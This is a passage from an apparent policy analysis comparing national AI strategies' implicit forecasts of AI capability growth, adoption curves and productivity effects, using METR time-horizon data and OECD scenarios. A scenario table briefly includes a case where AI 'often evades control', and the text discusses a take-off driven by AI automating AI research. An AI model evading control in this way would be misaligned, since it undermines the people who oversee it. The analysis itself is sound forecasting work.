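GO-Science reports a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a factor of 180, or about 7.5 doublings, in 23 months:

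23 / log₂(180) ≈ 3.1 months per doubling.

The calculation uses only two points, and the second, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate's 95 percent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. With the same formula, the lower limit gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and the upper limit gives 2.3 months. At the time, METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to its March note (METR, 2026). In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

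In November 2026, METR updated the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The 3.1-month doubling time implied by the British figures is therefore slightly too short. It would mean growth of about 15 times a year, compared with about ten times at 3.6 months. Both rates are far above the trend from 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year.

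The rise from 12 hours in February to 40 in November is very weak evidence that progress had slowed, even though it implies a doubling time of about five months. METR changed the tasks in between, and the February estimate could be several times too high or too low.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, whereas a plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

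Forecasters have tended to be too cautious about this measure. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, about a working week.

### What the measure leaves out

A 40-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 40 hours. It does not mean that the agent can run unattended for 40 hours, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. A 50% failure rate would be unacceptable in many jobs.

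METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The human completion times come from people with little background on the project, such as a new freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be faster. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

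Workplace data support that caution. OpenAI's November study, *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how the company's own researchers use coding agents. The agents complete 46 percent of delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50 percent horizon of a few hours at most, no more than about a tenth of METR's figure.

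The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability from benchmark scores and compares it with company data. His ratios imply horizons on real work of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

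Some of this gap may come from the tasks. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, and they probably assign harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam considers the objection about impossible tasks, and also the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data, is well ahead. These doubts about the exact ratios are reasonable, but they would have to explain a very large difference.

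Models also fall short on tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best recent models scored "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's general capability index.

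### Which scenarios still fit the evidence

The OECD's *Progress Stalls* scenario, as written, has already proved wrong. It has AI in 2030 roughly where it was in October 2025, but the software tasks that models can complete have since grown from a few hours long to about a week. Measurement error could not plausibly explain all of that increase. Progress could still stop tomorrow, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

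*Progress Slows* looks doubtful for software, where models can already do tasks that take days, four years earlier than the scenario expected. It still describes much other work fairly well, since AI there needs clear instructions and careful review.

The two slow British scenarios are harder to refute because their slowdown comes only after 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months for two more years, though, it would grow about a hundredfold, to roughly two years of full-time work. Even at the old pace of doubling every seven months, it would reach well over two months. For AI still to struggle with long, open-ended tasks in 2030, either the trend must end soon or success on tidy tasks must keep failing to carry over to messy ones. The company data make the second possibility quite credible.

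In *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, AI can do month-long work. On software tasks alone, the length of task AI can complete would have to double only twice to reach that level, which would take about seven months at the current pace and 14 at the old one. But these scenarios also require AI to do most of what a remote worker does, reliably, and Hong's results suggest that it cannot yet do so.

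*Take-Off* depends on whether AI speeds up AI research enough for each gain to accelerate the next. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to three times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Partly because of this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, two years before AI overtakes experts in the British scenario (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, according to an earlier company post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026).

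Some experimental evidence supports a speed-up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to make a training script run faster, each using one of two randomly assigned models. Those using the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But the pilot tested only one well-defined task. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Outsiders also cannot properly check the Anthropic estimate, because the published version is heavily redacted.

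The evidence is consistent with a strategy that depends on slow progress in ordinary offices, but not with one that depends on AI staying at its 2025 level. A strategy that works only if *Take-Off* is impossible is risky.

The grid below adapts the British scale for reading strategies. A high score is desirable on security and cooperation but not on labour displacement. A strategy may imply different scores in different chapters.

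| Uncertainty | Score of 1 in 2030 | Score of 5 in 2030 | Question to ask of a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work | Would the measures still work if AI could do a month's work alone, or if it never became reliable? |
| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries monopolise the frontier; access is costly | Many compete; open-weight models are about as good as closed ones | What happens if a foreign supplier raises prices or cuts off access? |
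| Security | AI often evades control; misuse is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended; misuse is rarer and milder | Do the safeguards need developers to be able to detect and correct failures? |
| Adoption | Regular use, but in certain tasks and sectors, with little autonomy | Firms and households use AI throughout work and life and give it much autonomy | Do the expected benefits need most firms to use AI, and by when? |
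| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers and creates many new roles | AI replaces large numbers of workers and creates few new roles | Would the training and welfare measures cope with large job losses? |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry causes conflict and disrupts supply chains | Rivals still compete but agree on standards; supply is fairly stable | Does the plan need other governments to share chips, models or safety rules? |

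## How far do the strategies assume AI capabilities will rise?

Few of the nine governments write down how capable they expect AI to become. The US Action Plan and Canada's *AI for All* never use the terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "superintelligence". Neither government discusses AI that does AI research, which sets off the rapid improvement in GO-Science's *Take-Off* scenario. The closest thing to a dated official forecast is a remark in a speech about the EU budget.

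If a strategy doesn't mention AGI, that is only weak evidence that officials don't expect it. They may expect AGI but avoid the term because its definition is disputed, or because they would then have to explain what they plan to do about it. Planning horizons, spending and review dates are better evidence of what officials expect, as long as the measure in question would fail if AI became much more or much less capable than expected.

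### The US Action Plan and later orders

The Action Plan's introduction forecasts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". The later chapters are more restrained and describe AI as being at an "early stage". The plan calls for military data centres that can withstand foreign spies, partly because of the "vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future". It also warns that the most powerful systems may create new dangers "in the near future", such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The plan treats further gains as likely but doesn't specify what level of capability AI will reach or when.

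On the day of the plan's release, Pethokoukis (2025), in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, called it a policy for competing with other countries rather than a blueprint for "navigating a world of superintelligence". Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) objected that officials had ignored how AGI would worsen the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can fully explain why a model produced a given output. The plan does recommend research on explaining and controlling models, but because the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. Models were already unpredictable in 2025, so the recommendation doesn't imply a forecast about later ones.

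In the chapter on adoption, according to the full text in AGORA, officials think the bottleneck may be the "limited and slow adoption" of AI, especially in large organisations, rather than the available models. They recommend test sites where companies can try AI with regulators' support, and technical standards for fields such as healthcare and farming. These measures would achieve little if the models of 2025 were not already good enough for wide use, so the plan assumes at least that level of capability, and officials more or less say so.

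America's AI Action Plan gives no clear limit to how far AI capabilities will rise. Officials want much more electricity for AI, but data centres would also need that power if many more people used existing models. Faster permits for data centres cost the government little if the demand never comes. The plan is also meant for "near-term execution", so it can leave out 2030 without assuming anything about it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations, although much of the work on infrastructure, energy and exports remained unfinished. The plan's text is therefore compatible with the administration having expected AI to level off, but it doesn't show that the administration did.

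Two later orders contain more definite forecasts. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The White House describes the programme's platform as "closed-loop", which usually means that AI proposes an experiment, automated equipment runs it, and the results guide the next proposal. This description strongly implies that AI will be able to choose experiments worth running, although the programme's computers and datasets would be useful even if AI couldn't.

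Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on advanced AI and security, works on a much shorter timescale. The Federal Register text gives the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to prioritise cyber defence. Better defences are useful however AI develops, but a 30-day deadline makes sense only if officials think AI can already help attackers a great deal, or soon will. The order strongly implies this forecast, which concerns a single ability rather than general intelligence.

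### Did the name "Super Intelligence" change any measure?

President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 may at first look like a forecast of something far more dramatic, but the passages quoted from it describe a very good tool, not superintelligence in the researchers' sense. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the administration's argument that frontier systems now do more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", and its praise for them because they "amplify human ingenuity". The president's own explanation, "It's not artificial, it's super", came in early December.

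The order changes the wording of official letters, websites, reports and new policy documents, but *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* explains that it leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants as they are. Replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the 2025 Action Plan would leave every agency with the same tasks, deadlines and money.

Agencies have applied the new wording inconsistently. Giella found a State Department page that presents Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence but then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department recently announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects listed had "AI" in their names.

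New measures did arrive at about the same time. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that six companies signed a voluntary safety accord on the day of the order. The president then announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Both measures may affect AI companies, but the administration could have adopted them under the old name.

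A new legal definition could matter more. The president gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* predicts that any change to the definition would affect the laws behind federal AI research and standards. If Congress changed only the label, those programmes would continue as before. If it limited the term to systems that outperform people, programmes for ordinary machine learning could lose part of their legal basis. Representative Ted Lieu of California already wants to reserve "SI" for language models that are at or near superintelligence. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "AI" regardless.

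So the renaming has not changed any measure in the Action Plan. The plan is compatible with a forecast of superintelligence but does not imply one. The June order is much better evidence of what the administration expects AI to do.

### The European Union's date for human-level reasoning

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in May 2025 that when governments negotiated the current EU budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). The Commission now expected this "already next year", in 2026.

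She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU had allocated 90 percent of its current budget from the start, based on plans from 2019 and 2020, and could move around less than 4 percent. She then said that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget cycle, which is due to run from 2028 to 2034. Her case for flexibility depends only on that uncertainty, so it would have been just as strong if she had given 2035 as the date, or no date at all.

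The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request asking where the date came from. After a lengthy process, the Commission cited statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, as Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*. On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published a letter from 73 scientists asking for the statement to be withdrawn, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later, more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed it, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025).

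The signatories called the claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and described the executives' statements as marketing. RTÉ reported that they asked von der Leyen to examine such claims carefully and seek impartial evidence. The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used generative AI in public documents without being open about it. The complaint referred to the reply that named the three executives, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025).

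The scientists were right about the Commission's sources. Heads of AI companies know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't, but they gain if governments believe that AGI is close. The Commission could have compared their claims with surveys of researchers and independent tests, but its reply mentions neither.

The letter's charge that the claim was inaccurate has held up less well. The year in von der Leyen's forecast is nearly over, and "approach human reasoning" is a vague phrase. Her forecast was fair for mathematics and programming but poor for ordinary office work, where the models Hong tested still fall short of an employee.

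The EU's plans contain a forecast of rapid progress, but they don't depend on the 2026 date. In the AI Continent Action Plan, published a month before the speech, the Commission writes that the next generation of frontier models is "expected to unlock a leap" in capabilities, and describes the direction as towards AGI. Shrishak and Birhane object to this passage as speculation embedded in policy. The passage is unusually clear evidence of what the Commission expected, so its grade is "stated".

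The instruments in the plan are much slower. The Commission wants at least to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The required growth is

3^(1/5) ≈ 1.25 or 3^(1/7) ≈ 1.17,

or between 17 and 25 percent a year. This probably understates the growth in computation, since new chips do more work for the same electricity. If performance per watt kept improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, as it has in leading AI supercomputers, the two effects together would give growth of about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year. The speed of the leading machines has doubled about every nine months, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year.

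Most of the new capacity would arrive between four and six years after the date in the speech. The target does not depend on that date, because officials would not have needed to change it if von der Leyen had withdrawn her statement. The modest growth rate does not show that the Commission privately expects slow progress, because scarce electricity and slow permits would explain it equally well. The plan's "gigafactories", very large public-private computing centres for training models, strongly imply a different forecast, that training frontier models will still take huge clusters when the buildings are ready.

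Von der Leyen has since changed her emphasis. In September 2026 she told the European Parliament that Europe need not develop frontier technology to gain the most from it. A year earlier she had described European AI as "essential to Europe's future independence" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*). In the 2026 speech she also called for companies to "pace the frontier" and promised to bring AI labs together to discuss how public authorities could help (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*). This proposal strongly implies that she expects capabilities to keep rising quickly, and perhaps too quickly, since it makes little sense to pace something that is about to slow down by itself.

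Her special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, works to an even shorter timetable. His strategic plan of 30 November 2026 treats the next 12 to 18 months as critical and proposes ten measures up to 2030, along with reforms to tax and the welfare state, according to Gaveas (2026), in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*. Reforms that broad suggest he expects AI to become more than a slightly better office tool. These are an adviser's proposals, which the Commission has not yet turned into policy.

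*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a plan written by a group of independent experts, starts from the assumption that AI will be very capable. It covers economic strength, protection from AI-enabled shocks and robust public institutions, but not how best to support the adoption of AI, which takes up much of the official strategies. This difference in topics reflects a difference in forecasts, because persuading small firms to try AI is less urgent if AI will soon transform society whatever governments do.

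### China: industrial technology or a race to AGI?

Analysts disagree most about China. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. It treated China as the main rival in a race to AGI. Other analysts think the Chinese government mostly wants AI for its factories, hospitals and offices, much as earlier governments wanted electricity or the internet.

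People who see a race can cite the State Council's 2017 plan, which aims for world-leading AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. The plan includes breakthroughs in "brain-inspired" intelligence, a more ambitious goal than industrial software requires. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot. Beijing's city government adopted measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* a month later. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), by William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University, also argues that Chinese institutes are pursuing routes to AGI that rely less on ever larger language models.

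The evidence for an industrial policy is more recent and more detailed. The State Council's AI Plus opinions of August 2025 set out how to use AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. They include targets for 2027 and 2030 for the spread of AI devices and agents, and don't mention AGI. Xi Jinping had told a Politburo study session that April to orient AI development strongly towards applications. The current five-year plan continues the AI Plus programme.

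Most of the AI Plus programme would still be useful if AGI never arrived. If AGI arrived in 2028, the targets for the share of people using AI agents in 2030 would seem largely irrelevant. The published measures therefore strongly imply that AI will remain a technology that people and firms apply to particular tasks, at least for most of the planning period. The measures are compatible with a state race to AGI, but they don't imply one.

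That grade doesn't rule out a race to AGI. A government with a secret AGI programme could publish the same industrial policy, and AI Plus does support basic research and new model designs. Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has described a path to superintelligence. The state could take over their work if it succeeded. American export controls also make it hard to tell whether China stresses applications by choice, because a government short of advanced chips has good reason to do so whatever it believes about AGI.

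American analysts can reasonably prepare for AGI without settling whether China is planning for it, because AGI could shift influence between the two governments either way. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how each might gain or lose influence as AGI develops. But China's published plans are not good enough evidence to cite as proof of a race.

### The other six governments

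The British plan has the most explicit forecast. Matt Clifford expects AI agents that can plan and act towards a goal very soon. He writes that if progress continues at the rate of the previous five years, AI will be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029. He also argues that the plan would be worthwhile even if progress slowed, so the plan as a whole doesn't depend on this forecast. An earlier British government went further in its 2021 National AI Strategy, promising to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's.

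The Government of Canada makes almost no forecast of AI capabilities, writing that AI is "moving faster than any strategy can anticipate." It nonetheless sets targets for 2031 and 2034, which are hardest to defend when nobody can foresee the technology. It also promises to review and update its plan but gives no date or trigger for doing so, which strongly implies that change will be gradual enough for officials to notice and respond in time.

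Canada's economic figures also suggest a moderate trajectory. The government cites forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year, before counting the effects of the strategy. Over eight years, that adds up to between 2 and 9 percent. Productivity would rise far more if AI outperformed experts at nearly everything and employers made full use of it.

Japan's cabinet intends to revise its AI Basic Plan every year, which is sensible when it is unclear how fast AI will improve. Yearly revision is compatible with almost any trajectory, although the plan could still go out of date between revisions in a future like *Take-Off*. The cabinet does bet on which kind of capability will matter, giving a prominent place to "physical AI", such as robots that combine AI with Japan's manufacturing expertise. Even in the OECD's fastest scenario, robots mostly still lag behind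 people in 2030.

South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers. Its science ministry runs a competition to build Korean foundation models, which are general models that developers adapt to many uses, and asks for at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Because the target is relative to those models, it contains no forecast of how capable AI will become. But it strongly implies that South Korea can afford to stay close to the leaders, however fast they advance.

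India's guidelines divide their recommendations into short, medium and long term without giving dates, so they fit fast and slow progress about equally well. Kenya's strategy runs to 2030 and aims to develop AI models for local needs. Some of these models could lose their purpose if imported ones became excellent in Kenyan languages, but Kenya might still want control over its data. The strategy is therefore compatible with a forecast that foreign models will remain weak in those languages, but does not imply it.

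| Government | What officials state about future capability | What the measures suggest | Grade of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | It will probably rise, with new security risks soon; no level given | AI can help attackers seriously now or within months | Strongly implied, by the June 2026 order |
| European Union | The next models will bring a leap towards AGI | Frontier training will still need huge clusters around 2030 | Strongly implied |
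| China | Chinese AI will lead the world by 2030 | AI will remain a technology that people apply to particular tasks | Strongly implied |
| United Kingdom | Rapid growth could make AI a dominant economic factor by 2029 | Researchers can do useful work well behind the frontier | Strongly implied |
| Canada | AI is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate | Change will be gradual enough for undated reviews | Strongly implied |
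| Japan | The plan will need frequent revision | AI will become useful in robots and factories | Strongly implied |
| South Korea | No fixed level; the target follows the leading models | A follower can afford to stay close to the frontier | Strongly implied |
| India | No dated forecast | Progress could be fast or slow | Only compatible |
| Kenya | No dated forecast | Imported models will remain weak in local languages | Only compatible |

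### Slow progress or slow absorption?

Most of these governments plan as if life in the early 2030s will be recognisable, with firms still choosing which tools to buy, students still training for jobs, and officials still having time to revise their plans. This could happen if AI improves slowly, or if it improves quickly but companies and public bodies take a long time to change how they work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that economies will absorb AI slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate the invention of AI methods from the later stages of building useful products, adopting them, and spreading them through the economy. Methods can advance quickly while the later stages take decades.

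Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to the electric motor. Factory owners at first gained little by replacing a steam engine with a large electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or courts demand evidence of safety. They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept, and expect people to keep control of AI. A government could agree with them about the delays and still reject these two views.

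The American and Canadian texts fit this account better than a forecast of slow progress. US officials see the problem as slow adoption rather than weak models. The Government of Canada reports that 78 percent of firms that don't use AI see no benefit for their products, and calls this a "translation problem" of finding practical uses. Clifford explicitly expects rapid growth. China's emphasis on applications fits both explanations.

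If these strategies depended on AI staying near its 2025 level, they would already have failed, but if they depend only on organisations absorbing AI slowly, they have not yet failed. A government relying on slow progress should watch the most capable models, while one relying on slow absorption should watch how many organisations let AI run whole processes without review.

The comparison with electricity has limits. A factory owner needed new machines and often a new building, whereas a software company can add an AI agent overnight to a program that millions of people already use. More capable AI might also do some of the reorganising itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that deciding whom to trust with a hospital or a bank would still be slow even if the software could be updated quickly, and they are probably right about those sectors.

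But some users have few such decisions to make. An AI company can use a new model in its own research within days, and a criminal doesn't need a regulator's approval. A strategy that relies on slow absorption may therefore be accurate about most workplaces but wrong about cyberattacks or automated AI research. The US administration seems to recognise this at least for cyberattacks, since it gave its security committee 30 days.

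## How fast do they assume AI will spread, and how much growth will follow?

Governments that expect organisations to adopt AI slowly have a reason to speed them up, and several have set numerical targets for adoption. China's and Canada's are the clearest. Each implies an adoption curve that can be checked against surveys.

### What the targets count

In its AI Plus document, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), China's State Council wants "new generation" smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. The State Council doesn't specify whether these are percentages of people, households, firms or devices, and the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* also found no guidance on how officials will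 measure penetration. If owning an AI phone counts, China could get most of the way to 90 percent as people replace their phones, without any factory or hospital changing how it works.

The Government of Canada aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 percent by 2034. The starting figure comes from a survey that asks whether a business used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months, and using a chatbot to answer customers is enough to qualify. Other definitions give very different starting points. *Canada's new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth* (Hemmadi and Osman, 2026) reports that the government puts adoption among small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) at about 8 percent, whereas the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada found that 30 percent of SMEs, already half the target share, use generative tools.

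The EU's 2030 target is that 75 percent of companies use AI, cloud computing or large-scale data analysis, so a company can count towards it without using any AI. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) states ministers' aim for the UK to be the fastest adopter in the G7, which it could achieve at almost any rate of adoption if the other members were slower. The US Action Plan sets no percentage target for adoption.

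### The targets as curves

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people use them at first, growth speeds up as non-users learn from users, and it slows again when few non-users are left. The simplest such curve is the *logistic*. If *p* is the share of possible users who have adopted by year *t*, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *rt*,

where *a* fixes the starting point. The left-hand side rises by the same amount, *r*, every year. While *p* is small, an *r* of 0.30 means about 35 percent more users each year.

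For China, the left-hand side is ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 in 2027 and ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20 in 2030. It rises by 1.35 in three years, so *r* ≈ 0.45. Going back two years from 2027 gives −0.05, so the model implies that penetration, however the State Council measures it, was already about 49 percent when it set the target in 2025. For comparison, China's internet information centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. For that share to reach 70 percent by the end of 2027, *r* would have to be about 0.56.

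For Canada, the left-hand side has to rise from ln(0.12 / 0.88) ≈ −1.99 to ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 in the eight years from 2026, so *r* ≈ 0.30.

| Curve | From | To | *r* per year | Years to go from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's targets | 70 percent in 2027 | 90 percent in 2030 | 0.45 | 10 |
| Canada's target, from the government's baseline | 12 percent in 2026 | 60 percent in 2034 | 0.30 | 15 |
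| Canada's target, from the 2026 survey | 19.2 percent in 2026 | 60 percent in 2034 | 0.23 | 19 |
| Canadian businesses, measured | 6.1 percent in 2024 | 12.2 percent in 2025 | 0.76 | 6 |
| Canadian businesses, measured | 12.2 percent in 2025 | 19.2 percent in 2026 | 0.54 | 8 |

The measured figures come from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), published a week after the strategy. The government's figure for "today", 12 percent, was a year old, and adoption had since risen to 19.2 percent. The target curve, which starts from 12 percent in 2026, doesn't reach that level until early 2028. If adoption kept growing at last year's logistic rate (*r*), it would pass 60 percent in late 2029, more than four years ahead of the target.

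*r* fell from 0.76 to 0.54 between the two years, so the target may be harder to reach than it first appears. If *r* kept shrinking by the same proportion each year, adoption would level off at about 46 percent and never reach 60. Two yearly changes are too few to tell which path adoption will follow.

The model's ceiling of 100 percent is also almost certainly too high. In the 2026 survey, 40 percent of Canadian businesses said AI was not relevant to them. If they are right and remain so, the ceiling is 60 percent, which a logistic curve would approach but never reach. The target therefore strongly implies that many firms that now see no use for AI will find one.

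Firms' stated plans are not much help in predicting adoption. The Canadian government writes that 12 percent of businesses used AI by mid-2025, "rising to 14.5 percent planning to do so" by mid-2026. But Li and Liu, in *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms*, describe the 14.5 percent as an *additional* group of firms. If they are right, adoption should have reached nearly 27 percent and firms carried out only about half of their plans, whereas on the government's reading firms comfortably exceeded them.

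China's curve is weaker evidence of what officials expect. The State Council addressed its opinions to provincial governments and ministries, and it may have chosen round numbers such as 70 and 90 percent to tell local officials what to work on. The targets are compatible with a forecast of very fast diffusion, but the State Council could have published the same ones while privately expecting 60 percent by 2027.

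Businesses in the countries that publish comparable figures started from similar levels of AI adoption. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a paper by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, puts business adoption in mid-2025 at 34 percent in the UK, 36 percent in the US and 37 percent in the EU. The paper calls such surveys "rough proxies" for effective use, because the results depend on question wording and firm size.

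### From adoption to growth

Economists usually estimate the effect of AI on productivity by multiplying three numbers:

productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × share of firms that adopt it.

*Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, an OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, assumes that AI makes workers who use it 30 percent more productive, the average of the three most precise experimental results. It estimates that AI could speed up 50 to 80 percent of tasks in knowledge-intensive services such as finance, but only about 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. For the spread of AI, it considers three paces: the slow pace of electricity, the fast pace of mobile phones, and the pace of computers and the internet in between. For Canada, the US, the UK and Germany, this gives adoption of between 30 and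 about 60 percent in 2034.

In a sector where half of the tasks are exposed and 60 percent of firms adopt, the gain over the decade is

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.09, or 9 percent.

With 30 percent adoption it would be 4.5 percent. Across the G7, the full model gives 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year.

Canada's target of 60 percent AI adoption by 2034 matches the top of the OECD range for that year. Neither document mentions a connection, but the figures imply that Canadian ministers are planning for AI to spread through firms about as fast as mobile phones did.

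The two percentages measure different things, though. Filippucci and colleagues count only firms that use AI regularly in core business functions, and their model treats those firms as using it for every exposed task. Most Canadian adopters use AI far less than that. Only a quarter of the businesses that Statistics Canada counts as AI users, or under 5 percent of all businesses, use large language models. About 14 percent of AI users, or under 3 percent of all businesses, have AI-based decision systems, although that 14 percent is more than double the share a year earlier.

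So Canada could reach 60 percent and get only a small part of the growth. Its plan strongly implies that firms that try AI will go on to use it throughout their work. The UK government is more open about this problem. It writes that the real gains will come from "deep adoption", in which firms redesign their processes around AI, and concedes that this is harder than using AI to draft emails.

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower estimate with a similar calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that about 20 percent of the work done in the US economy was exposed to AI, but that firms would find it profitable to automate only 23 percent of that within ten years. This leaves 4.6 percent of the work. With a cost saving of about 14 percent on those tasks, total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, would rise by

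0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent in a decade.

At the other end, Bellon and colleagues cite estimates as high as 35 percent over a decade, or about 3 percent a year. Their survey of the research helps explain the wide range. Economists put the share of tasks that AI could support at anything from 23 to 80 percent, and the gain on each task at 15 to 55 percent. If every firm adopted AI, multiplying the two low figures would give a gain of 3.5 percent, and multiplying the two high ones would give 44 percent, about thirteen times as much. The OECD's adoption scenarios for Canada differ by a factor of only two. Economists therefore disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how many tasks AI can support and how much it improves each one, and much less because they disagree about how many firms will use it.

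The OECD estimates also depend on old technology, because Filippucci and colleagues take their exposure figures from a study of what 2023 language models could do, alone or with extra software built on top. Models have improved so much at programming since 2023 that the exposure figures for programming are probably too low, but it is less clear whether the figures are too low for a whole economy. Filippucci and colleagues accept that growth could be much faster with AGI.

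### Where the governments' headline figures come from

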